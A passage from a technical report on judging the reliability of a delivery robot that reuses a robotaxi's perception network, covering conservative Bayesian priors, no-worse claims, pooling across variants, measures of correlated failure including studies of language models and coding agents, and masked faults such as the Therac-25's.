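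Few people can defend a prior that assigns a probability to every possible pfd, yet when tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on that prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor instead states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst answer.

Suppose B's team wants 95 percent confidence that B's pfd is no higher than 0.01. The method has four steps:

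1. The team states what it can defend. From A's record and tests of the network behind B's cameras, it is 80 percent confident that B's pfd is 0.001 or lower. It says nothing about the remaining 20 percent.
2. It finds the worst prior that fits. This puts the 80 percent at exactly 0.001 and the 20 percent just above 0.01, because a system that only just misses the target is the hardest one to catch by testing.
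3. It updates both parts after n tests without a failure. The first becomes 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ and the second 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ.
4. It divides the first part by the sum of the two, which gives its confidence that B meets the target.

That confidence reaches 95 percent after 173 tests, compared with 299 for testing alone. But if the team can defend only 50 percent confidence at the first step, it needs 326 tests, more than testing alone requires. The comparison is rough because the 299 tests limit the chance that a bad system passes, while the other two figures are based on the probability that B itself is good enough.

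Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to fatal accidents. If a company is 90 percent confident before road testing that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10 percent confident, it needs 476 million. Most of the reduction comes from the company's prior confidence, so an assessor should spend most of the time examining the basis for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, separate from the learned ones, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

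The assessor who needed 4,602 tests would need 46,861 under one conservative version of the same beliefs. After a failure, some sets of beliefs are too sparse to support any claim, however many successes follow. The method is also cautious only about the prior. It usually assumes that test results are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

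### What a no-worse claim is worth

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two systems, an old system A and its replacement B. An assessor who knows A well may be able to say little about B except that it is probably no worse. The paper expresses this *no-worse claim* as c, the probability that B's pfd (probability of failure on demand) is no higher than A's.

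Suppose A's pfd is known to be pA. With probability c, B's pfd is at most pA. With probability 1 − c the claim is wrong, and then nothing rules out a B that fails every time. So B's expected pfd, the average over everything the assessor thinks possible, is at most:

c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − pA)

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and the assessor is 90 percent confident that B is no worse, the bound on B's probability of failure on demand is about 0.1, a thousand times A's. Nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent doubt. To lower the bound to 0.001, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9 percent confident.

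That is the position before anyone has tested B. A system that fails every time would fail the first test, so even a few passes rule out the worst possibilities. The table uses Littlewood and colleagues' formula for failure-free tests to show how quickly the bound falls as B passes more tests. The last column gives the expected pfd for an assessor who has no record from A and initially considers every pfd equally likely.

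| Failure-free tests of B | Highest expected pfd with A's record and a 90% no-worse claim | Expected pfd without A's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.001 |

After 100 tests of B, the assessor with A's record can claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) about 20 times lower than the assessor without it, even while making worst-case assumptions. A's record is therefore very useful when combined with tests of B, but a poor substitute for them. The record also has to be good, and showing a pfd of 0.0001 by failure-free operation takes about 30,000 demands.

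The bound never falls below pA, however many tests B passes. The claim is only that B is no worse than A, so the worst case is always that B is exactly as good as A. An assessor can lower the bound further only with evidence that A's pfd may be much lower than pA. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99 percent sure that A's pfd is at most 0.001 and 90 percent sure that B is no worse than A. After 10,000 failure-free tests of B, the bound is still 0.001. If the assessor also thinks there is an even chance that A has no faults, the bound falls to 0.000037. Believing there is an even chance of no faults may be reasonable for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but nobody could defend that belief for a network that recognises pedestrians.

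### Why the old system's record makes an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the distribution of A's possible pfds as the prior for B can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. That certainty makes the shortcut look cautious.

Suppose A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1. B's pfd is 0.01 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so B is never worse than A and may be five times better. B then passes 100 tests.

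| | Prior that fits B | A's distribution used as B's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pfds | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Expected pfd before testing | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| Chance of 100 passes in the worse case | 13% | 0.003% |
| Expected pfd after 100 passes | 0.0127 | 0.0100 |

Before testing, A's distribution gives the more cautious figure. But a system with a pfd of 0.1 would almost never pass 100 tests, so once B has passed them, an assessor who used A's distribution feels sure that B's pfd is 0.01. B's real worse case is 0.02, and a system with that pfd passes 100 tests fairly often. In this example, using A's distribution for B gives an optimistic figure from the 32nd test onwards.

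The error here is about a fifth, but it can be larger. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, A's expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.001 and B is certain to be no worse than A. After 100,000 failure-free tests, B's expected pfd could be as high as 0.000026, whereas using A's distribution for B would give about 0.000009.

This matters for AI systems because engineers usually remove the most obvious failures first. If B's team fixes everything that made A fail often, the remaining faults will rarely show up in a test, so a test without failures rules out less for B than it would have for A.

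The same problem arises when an unchanged system moves to easier conditions. Littlewood and colleagues note that their results also apply to this case, with two environments in place of two systems.

### Which evidence supports a no-worse claim

Salako and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, each with its own reason for doubt.

| Evidence | Why the new case should be no worse | Reason for doubt |
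|---|---|---|
| Engineers built a replacement to the same specification with better methods | Better methods usually leave fewer faults | This may be a poor product of good methods, or the old one a lucky product of worse ones |
| Engineers fixed known faults in the old system | The failures they caused should stop | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor to the old system | The new system fails only where the old one also failed | The added part can cause failures of its own |
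| The old record comes from tests with extra demands of the kinds that strain the hardware | Real use has fewer of the hard demands | The team may have misjudged which demands are hard |
| The old record comes from tests with extra demands of the kinds that exposed software faults in earlier products | Such demands cause more failures on average | This product may differ from the earlier ones |
| A product with a good record moves to a place with fewer of the inputs known to cause trouble | Its category of product usually does well there | It may do worse, possibly much worse |

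The safety monitor gives the strongest support because the reasoning holds whatever the old system's probability of failure on demand was. A replacement built by better methods gives weaker support because the reasoning relies on what such methods usually achieve rather than on a comparison of the two systems.

A delivery robot that reuses a robotaxi's network fits none of these rows. Its planner and body are new, and its conditions are harder for the network. In the earlier example of open scenes and close crowds, the robot's pfd was about ten times the car's. An assessor who knew that would have to reject the no-worse claim, even though the network is identical.

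A value for c is harder to justify than the claim itself. Salako and colleagues suggest using history, such as how often similar fixes have made similar systems worse. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case of anyone putting a number on such a belief. For bug fixes, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to damage it. With c at 0.5, the bound on B's expected pfd before testing is at least 0.5.

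A longer record from the old system does not always reduce the evidence needed for the new one. In an example by Salako and colleagues, a company moves its cars to a second city and wants 95 percent confidence that they have no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles there. If it ignores the first city, it needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the second. If it uses the method that counts both cities and has only a short record from the first, it needs more than 75.5 million. A longer record from the first city lowers the requirement, but the requirement starts to rise again once that record passes roughly 500 million miles.

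This happens because the worst prior includes the possibility that cars which are extremely safe in the first city are just bad enough to miss the target in the second. Every additional safe mile in the first city makes that possibility more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find it absurd and advise assessors to look for evidence that excludes it. That is sensible, but an assessor who keeps adding beliefs until the answer looks right could justify almost anything. Salako and colleagues warn against this, calling it "unethical and dangerous" to choose a form of belief because it gives the best result. An assessor can guard against this by writing down the beliefs, and the evidence for each, before doing the calculation.

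### When the conditions change and the system does not

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quantify how much new evidence old evidence can replace. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and the company wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14 percent of scenarios in winter and 9 percent in summer. Partly for this reason, they set 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They want to support the claim that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

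With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the confidence in that claim is at least 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this minimum to about 89.9 percent. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, an average of roughly eight for each summer scenario. Each further winter scenario adds less, because the assumed beliefs limit how far the confidence can rise.

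The eight-to-one rate comes from a worked example with chosen numbers, so a company can't apply it to its own records. The rate would change with a weaker no-worse claim or a different target.

The example also changes only the season, not the car, and the paper leaves changes to the system for future work. For a new system, fewer adverse scenarios are not enough to support a no-worse claim, because the system may fail more often in ordinary ones. Suppose the old car fails in 1 of 100 adverse scenarios and 1 of 10,000 ordinary ones, so that its pfd is about 0.0015 in winter and 0.0010 in summer. A new car with a different planner handles adverse scenarios equally well but fails in 1 of 1,000 ordinary ones. Its pfd in summer is about 0.0018, which is higher than the old car's in winter, and weather statistics could not have shown this.

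In B, both the system and the conditions change, so its team would need a separate argument for each: that the robot is no worse than the car in each kind of situation, and that the difficult kinds are no more common on pavements than on roads. If the team were 90 percent confident in each argument, it could be sure of only 80 percent confidence in both together, because the two 10 percent doubts can add up.

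### Pooling data across variants

Companies often have several older systems, such as five models of delivery robot that share a network and most of their software. A *hierarchical model* combines their records without assuming that they are all equally reliable. The nuclear industry has used a version with two stages. Each system has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution for the whole family. Analysts estimate that distribution from the records of all the systems, then use it as the prior for a new system's failure rate.

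The family's record should count for more when its members have failed at similar rates. Suppose five older models fail in about 1 percent of encounters on average, and a new sixth model fails 4 times in its first 100 encounters. If the older models were all close to 1 percent, their record might count as 1,000 encounters with 10 failures. The estimate for the new model would then be (10 + 4) / (1,000 + 100), or 1.3 percent. If the older models varied widely, their record might count as only 50 encounters with half a failure, and the estimate would be (0.5 + 4) / (50 + 100), or 3 percent.

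The first estimate treats most of the four failures as bad luck. That is reasonable if the sixth model belongs to the family, but if its new camera position makes the network fail more often, the other models' good record hides the problem. An assessor should look at the new model's own results alongside the pooled estimate, and investigate if they are far apart.

Pooling requires several assumptions:

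- The same kind of process produced every member, and nothing known about the new one sets it apart.
- The members operate in similar conditions, or the model corrects for the differences.
- Once the family's distribution is known, one member's failure rate gives no further information about another's.
- There are enough members to show how much they vary.

Littlewood and colleagues think the similarity is hard to show in practice, especially for software. They also point out that the assessor still needs a prior for the whole family, which is even harder to defend than a prior for one system.

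A and B do not meet most of these conditions. One robotaxi is not enough to measure how much the members of a family vary, and the inventory shows that separate teams built the planner, body and brakes. A family of robots built on one platform is a much better candidate.

### Giving credit to parts separately

B's team could instead count A's record only for the parts that B reuses. In *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems Upgraded with Fault-Tolerant Off-the-Shelf Software*, Popov (2012) studied an older system in which engineers replace one component and keep the rest. He wanted to use both the unchanged part's record and the new component's record elsewhere. He argues that a good record elsewhere can support a favourable prior but cannot guarantee that the component will work reliably in its new setting.

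Popov's system has four parts: the unchanged part, two new channels that back each other up, and the interface that connects them to the rest. On any demand, each part either works or fails, which gives 16 combinations and 15 separate probabilities to estimate. Nobody has sound beliefs about all of them. Popov proposes studying a few parts at a time and using the detailed results to correct a simpler model of the whole system. In his invented test cases, this often, but not always, made the predictions more accurate.

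He attributes to the interface every failure that the other parts cannot explain, an approach that is useful even without the mathematics. In B, the connection between the network and the new planner has no record, because A's network has only supplied A's planner. A company that multiplies the recorded reliabilities of good parts but leaves out the connection will overestimate the reliability of the whole system.

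The team can most defensibly use A's record to support a starting belief about B. It can sort A's drives by situation and keep those that resemble B's, such as slow driving near pedestrians, then check the network's detections on images from B's own cameras. If this raised the team's confidence from 50 to 80 percent that B's pfd is 0.001 or lower, the team would need 173 failure-free encounters for the 0.01 target instead of 326. Any encounters the team cannot set up before launch would have to come from a phased release, with people supervising the robots.

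## Measuring how often the systems fail on the same inputs

Even a reliable estimate of B's failure rate does not show whether B fails in the same situations as A. The company needs to know this if it runs A and B in one city, where low sun could affect both in the same hour, or if it wants to test B on A's known failures. The direct way to find out is to give both systems the same inputs and count how many inputs make both fail.

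### The failure table

The team first writes one definition of failure for both systems, A and B, such as failing to slow down for a person in the machine's path. It then chooses inputs without looking at how either system did on them, runs both systems on every input, and sorts the inputs into four groups: both fail, only A fails, only B fails, or neither fails.

When the team tests only the shared perception network, "the same input" can mean the same image. When it tests the whole systems, the input has to be the same scene, such as a person stepping off the kerb at a crossing, simulated once from A's cameras and once from B's lower ones. The two runs diverge as soon as the machines react, so the team matches them by their starting scene.

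Suppose 10,000 scenes give these invented counts:

| | B fails | B works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A works | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Independence predicts one joint failure here, and the team found 60. The *ratio to independence* compares the two figures:

ratio = share of inputs on which both fail / (A's failure rate × B's failure rate)

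The ratio here is 0.006 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 60. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to fail on different inputs.

The *phi coefficient* is Pearson's r applied to two columns of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each failure. If pA and pB are the two failure rates and pAB is the share of inputs on which both fail, then:

phi = (pAB − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

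Phi is 1 if the systems fail on exactly the same inputs and 0 if their failures are independent. In the table it is about 0.6. The formula can also be used to calculate how often two systems fail together from phi and their individual failure rates. If each system fails on 1 percent of inputs and phi is 0.6, both fail on 0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.6 percent, of inputs. This is about 60 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

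Either number can mislead on its own. The ratio's maximum depends on the failure rates. For two identical systems, the ratio is 100 if they fail on 1 percent of inputs but only 2 if they fail on half. Phi can be low when the failure rates are very different, even if the overlap is as large as possible. In an earlier example, A failed in 10 of 10,000 situations and B failed in 500, including all of A's 10. The ratio is 20, the highest possible with those rates, but phi is only 0.14. An assessor who saw only phi might dismiss the overlap, even though B failed every time A did. Asking for the four counts is safest.

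The table also doesn't show how each system failed. Researchers who study language models often measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the same test, this rate can be very different from the rate at which models fail on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

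### Some inputs are hard for every system

A ratio above 1 does not prove that two systems share a component. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), two researchers at NASA, showed mathematically that systems built by separate teams should also fail together. Their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. Call the *difficulty* of an input the chance that a newly built system fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their systems fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs:

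chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value expected if the systems failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two systems share no components, and each independently fails with probability 0.1 on the same 10 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. Of 10,000 inputs, 1,000 are hard, and each system fails on about 100 of them. Both fail on about 10 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is ten times the 1 joint failure expected if failures were independent across all 10,000 inputs. Among the 1,000 hard inputs alone, the ratio of actual to expected joint failures would be 1.

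*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the same result for two systems that may find different inputs hard, such as an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. The variance becomes a covariance, which is positive if the inputs that are hard for one system also tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller showed in the 1980s that teams required to use different methods can in principle produce systems that fail together less often than independent systems would, because the inputs that defeat one method may be easy for the other.

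### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson used real programs to test whether failures are independent in *N-version programming*, where a computer runs several separately written programs and compares their answers. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

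Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor, using 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's. Programs failed on the same inputs so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level.

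Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then examined the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The programs were extremely reliable individually, but a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures. The researchers concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such faults. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used versions of only one program, written by students, so it cannot show how large the effect is in other software, but it does show that nobody should assume independence.

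Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs. If the programs failed independently, the expected number would be about 115.

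The ratio of 3.7 understates how strongly failures coincided, because the worst program failed so often that chance overlaps with it make up roughly three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, 2.7 joint failures were expected and 419 occurred, a ratio of 155. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 had a phi of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and another 56 had a phi of zero or less, meaning that their failures were not positively correlated.

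The most common cause was a single mistake in computing the smallest circle that contains three points, which two of the 15 conditions require. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the triangle they form has an obtuse angle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses. Ron and colleagues trace many joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle condition seems to be hard rather than ambiguous, so clearer wording might not have helped.

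Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used more varied tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers kept the solutions that passed three basic tests and ran them on further ones. For each pair of faulty solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. On ordinary tests, about 66 percent of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. The overlap was greater when the same model wrote both solutions, but most of the correlation remained when different models wrote them.

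They also read about 650 of the faulty solutions. For one problem, 34 solutions showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, although most of the solutions contained the same underlying mistake. A failure table would show only partial overlap between such programs, so a low ratio does not prove that two systems have different faults.

### What a shared origin adds

Some inputs are hard for every system, so researchers measure what a shared component adds by comparing systems that have something in common with systems that do not. The early work is now mainly of historical interest. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data had a more reliable effect than sharing models. The effect of shared data was generally larger for individual people than for groups, so an assessor who compares only group averages can miss it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning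 Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) extended the question to commercial systems already in use.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

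Kim and colleagues then estimated the effect of each shared feature while holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, the same developer added 2.2 points. In the résumé ratings, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

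Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models of average accuracy, making one more accurate by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points, and the effect was larger if the other model was also accurate. The pattern held even for models with different developers and architectures.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stand out for giving the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An assessor who sees such a figure should ask both suppliers whether one model derives from the other.

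Other studies have found that errors correlate strongly between models, but that a shared family adds little to the correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models answered questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65, after allowing for extreme values, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from another study, and questions with more surprising outcomes would raise the correlation for anyone who answered them.

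### When every system fails at once

A company with three or more products on one network also needs to know how often they all fail on the same input, and comparing the products two at a time doesn't show this. Suppose three robots each fail in 100 of 10,000 scenes, and every pair has 20 failures in common. All three robots fail together in 20 scenes if every pair shares the same 20, but in none if each pair shares a separate set of 20. In both cases, each pair fails together 20 times as often as it would if the robots' failures were independent.

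Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition-mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1 percent. For smaller sets of models, the prediction was accurate for two and grew steadily worse as the sets grew. Chen attributes this to a few questions that all the models get wrong, a pattern that no figure for pairs can capture. The team should therefore run all the products on the same inputs and count how often they all fail.

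Chen also compared model families, using 15 models from nine providers. On a mixture of easier tests, phi averaged 0.53 for pairs of models from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Failures were again more correlated between models from the same provider, but the difference was much smaller than the correlation already present between models from different providers.

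### Shared origin, hard inputs and rising accuracy

A common origin, hard inputs, and improvements to the systems themselves can each raise the overlap between two systems' failures. The effect of improvement is the least obvious. Suppose two unrelated systems each fail half the time on the same 1 percent of scenes and 2 percent of the time on the other 99 percent. Each system fails in about 2.5 percent of scenes, and both fail in 0.29 percent, which is about 5 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. If engineers then reduce the failure rate in the ordinary scenes to 0.2 percent, each system fails in 0.7 percent of scenes and both fail in 0.25 percent, but the ratio rises to about 51. It rises because each system's own failure rate fell much more than the joint rate.

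The studies deal with the three causes in different ways.

| Study | Common origin | Hard inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | No comparison: all the programmers worked separately | No correction | Expected overlap uses each program's own failure rate |
| Ron and colleagues | Same harness against different harnesses, and pairs across languages | No statistical correction, but the researchers read the faulty code | Expected overlap uses each program's own failure rate |
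| Nogueira and colleagues | Same model against different models | Separate scores for ordinary tests and edge cases | Expected overlap uses each program's own number of failures |
| Kim and colleagues | Regression on developer and architecture | No correction | Regression includes accuracy, and only questions that both models missed count |
| Chen | Same provider against different providers | No correction in this comparison | No correction in this comparison |

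None of these studies fully isolates the effect of a common origin. Using each program's own failure rate prevents two programs from looking correlated merely because both fail often, but it does not remove the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to being right. Accurate models may therefore agree on errors partly because the questions they still miss have one tempting wrong answer.

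B's team can run a cleaner test than any of these because it decides what B shares with A. In the invented results for transfer, B succeeded in 95 percent of encounters after 200 hours of new recordings, whether its network started from A's weights or from scratch. The team can run both versions and A's original network on the same 2,000 simulated scenes, and each version of B should fail in about 100 of them. Suppose the version that started from A's weights shares 60 of its failures with A's network, and the version trained from scratch shares 30. The inherited weights probably explain the difference, because both versions have the same accuracy and were tested on the same scenes.

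The 30 remaining failures are not all due to hard scenes. If both versions learned from A's labels, some may come from mistakes in those labels. The team could also compare against an outside network of similar accuracy, but that network may not be fully independent either. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors typically train on overlapping public data, so a comparison with an outside model tends to understate how much a common origin contributes.

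### How many joint failures are enough

The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of joint failures, not on the number of inputs. If joint failures occur separately from one another, standard statistics give these ranges for the number that a typical test of the same size would produce:

| Joint failures found | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
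| 50 | 37.1 to 65.9 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

If independence predicts one joint failure and a test finds five, that is good evidence that the systems do not fail independently, since chance would produce five or more in fewer than one in 200 tests. But the true ratio of joint failures to the number predicted by independence could be anywhere from about 2 to 12. About 20 joint failures are a sensible minimum for quoting this ratio, and about 100 are needed to estimate it to within roughly 20 percent. Chen's 17 questions are just short of 20, and the interval for the 5.2 percent is 3.0 to 8.1 percent. In Chen's test on programming problems, all the models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9 percent, with an interval of 2.6 to 17.6 percent.

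The number of inputs needed to find 20 joint failures rises steeply as systems become more reliable:

| Failure rate of each system | Phi of 0.6 | Ten times the independent rate | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,300 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 330,000 | 200 million | 2 billion |

Strong correlation is therefore fairly easy to detect, but confirming that very reliable systems fail independently is practically impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that, for software on which lives depend, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify it either.

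If the team already has a long list of A's failures, it can skip most of the work. The ratio to independence also equals B's failure rate on the inputs where A fails, divided by B's failure rate on all inputs, so the team can estimate it by running B on A's known failures and on a separate random sample. If B fails on 60 of 100 known failures, its failure rate on such inputs is between 50 and 70 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This works only if A still fails on the listed inputs, which may no longer be true if engineers have since retrained the shared network on those scenes.

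Counting frames instead of events can make the overlap between two systems' failures look larger or more certain than it is. If both systems miss the same pedestrian for ten seconds at ten frames a second, the team should count one event, not 100 failures.

Wrong labels have a similar effect, because an error in the answer key makes every correct system appear to fail on the same input. Suppose A and B each fail independently on 1 percent of inputs, and one label in 1,000 is wrong. The measured ratio would be about 9 instead of 1. Label errors do not explain every correlation. In the study of small models and numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5 percent. But the team should check every joint failure by hand before using it in a calculation. Faulty scoring can have the same effect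 as faulty labels. Chen had to rescore all the answers after finding that the original software had marked down models that gave long answers, in one case by 26 percentage points.

### Correlation that ordinary tests miss

Two systems that fail independently in common conditions can still fail together in rare ones. Suppose 99 percent of scenes have ordinary light, in which A and B each fail 1 percent of the time, independently. In the other 1 percent, low sun shines into the cameras, and the network they share misses a person half the time, so both systems fail. A test set recorded only in ordinary light would give a ratio of 1 between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate expected if failures were independent. In real use, each system would fail in about 1.5 percent of scenes, both would fail in about 0.5 percent, and the ratio would be about 23.

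Drawing scenes at random from real use avoids this error only if the sample is large. A random set of 1,000 scenes would contain about 10 with low sun and produce about 5 joint failures, too few for a reliable estimate. The team should instead stage or simulate several hundred low-sun scenes and make a separate failure table for them. It should then weight the joint failure rate from each table by how often that table's conditions occur. It should not weight the ratios, because each system fails half the time in low sun, so the ratio is only 2 even though the systems fail on exactly the same scenes (phi is 1).

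Nogueira and colleagues looked for this effect by testing edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows. Their overlap score, which is zero under independence, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures become more alike under harder conditions. However, the larger number of edge cases could explain most of this increase, because the score equals phi multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so the score would have risen to about 3.0 even if phi had stayed the same. Their comparison of models is more convincing. The gap between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models grew from 0.36 on ordinary tests to 0.78 on edge cases, while the extra tests would explain a rise to only about 0.53. A shared model therefore seems to matter more on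 difficult inputs.

A test's format can also hide joint failures. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice answers, there was practically no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 wrong. If dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is almost certain to guess correctly and appear to know something the others don't. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so some of the 10 may reflect grading errors, but the graders mostly agreed with one another.

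## Finding failures and weaknesses that sharing hides

A failure table counts only the failures that somebody notices, and sharing components can hide failures in three ways. The older system may compensate for a fault in a shared component, two systems with the same blind spot may agree, or the test may depend on the shared component. Ordinary tests also miss weaknesses that appear only when somebody attacks the system.

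### The fault that was already in the Therac-20

A *masked fault* causes no visible failure because something else in the system compensates for it. The Therac-25 radiation machine had inherited one. Its engineers adapted the software of an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines for electron-beam treatments from another, the Therac-20 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

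At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly went back to correct it. One part of the software had already read the old entry and did not reread it, while another part set up the equipment for the new one. The machine then delivered a massive overdose. This happened to two patients, in March and April 1986, and both died. The first was supposed to receive 180 rads but received 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations.

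Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, then checked whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. He could not reproduce it at first, but he noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. New students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections set off the same software fault. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, whereas the Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection.

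The Therac-20's safe record therefore depended on both its software and its circuits. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone. Ariane 5's reused software failed because the flight path had changed, while the Therac-25's failed because the machine's designers had left out a protection. An inventory would have helped here too, since the manufacturer's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

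### Corrections that never enter the record

In a self-driving car, a human supervisor can play the part of the protective circuits. Suppose the network that A and B share makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and A's supervisor corrects 99 of every 100 such errors in time. The rate of failures in A's record is then:

recorded failure rate = error rate × share of errors that nobody corrects

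After 100,000 encounters in A, the network has made 100 dangerous errors, but only one incident has been recorded. If B has no supervisor and nothing else to compensate for the errors, it will have about 100 incidents in the same number of encounters, while an assessor who looked only at A's incidents would expect one.

In the Tempe crash this protection failed, because the operator was looking down.

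Other people also compensate for a robot's errors. Remote assistants help it out of trouble, drivers swerve, and pedestrians step aside. Pedestrians may not step aside when B approaches from behind, or once they are used to robots that always stop. A planner can also hide errors. For example, A's planner ignores brief false detections that would make B stop.

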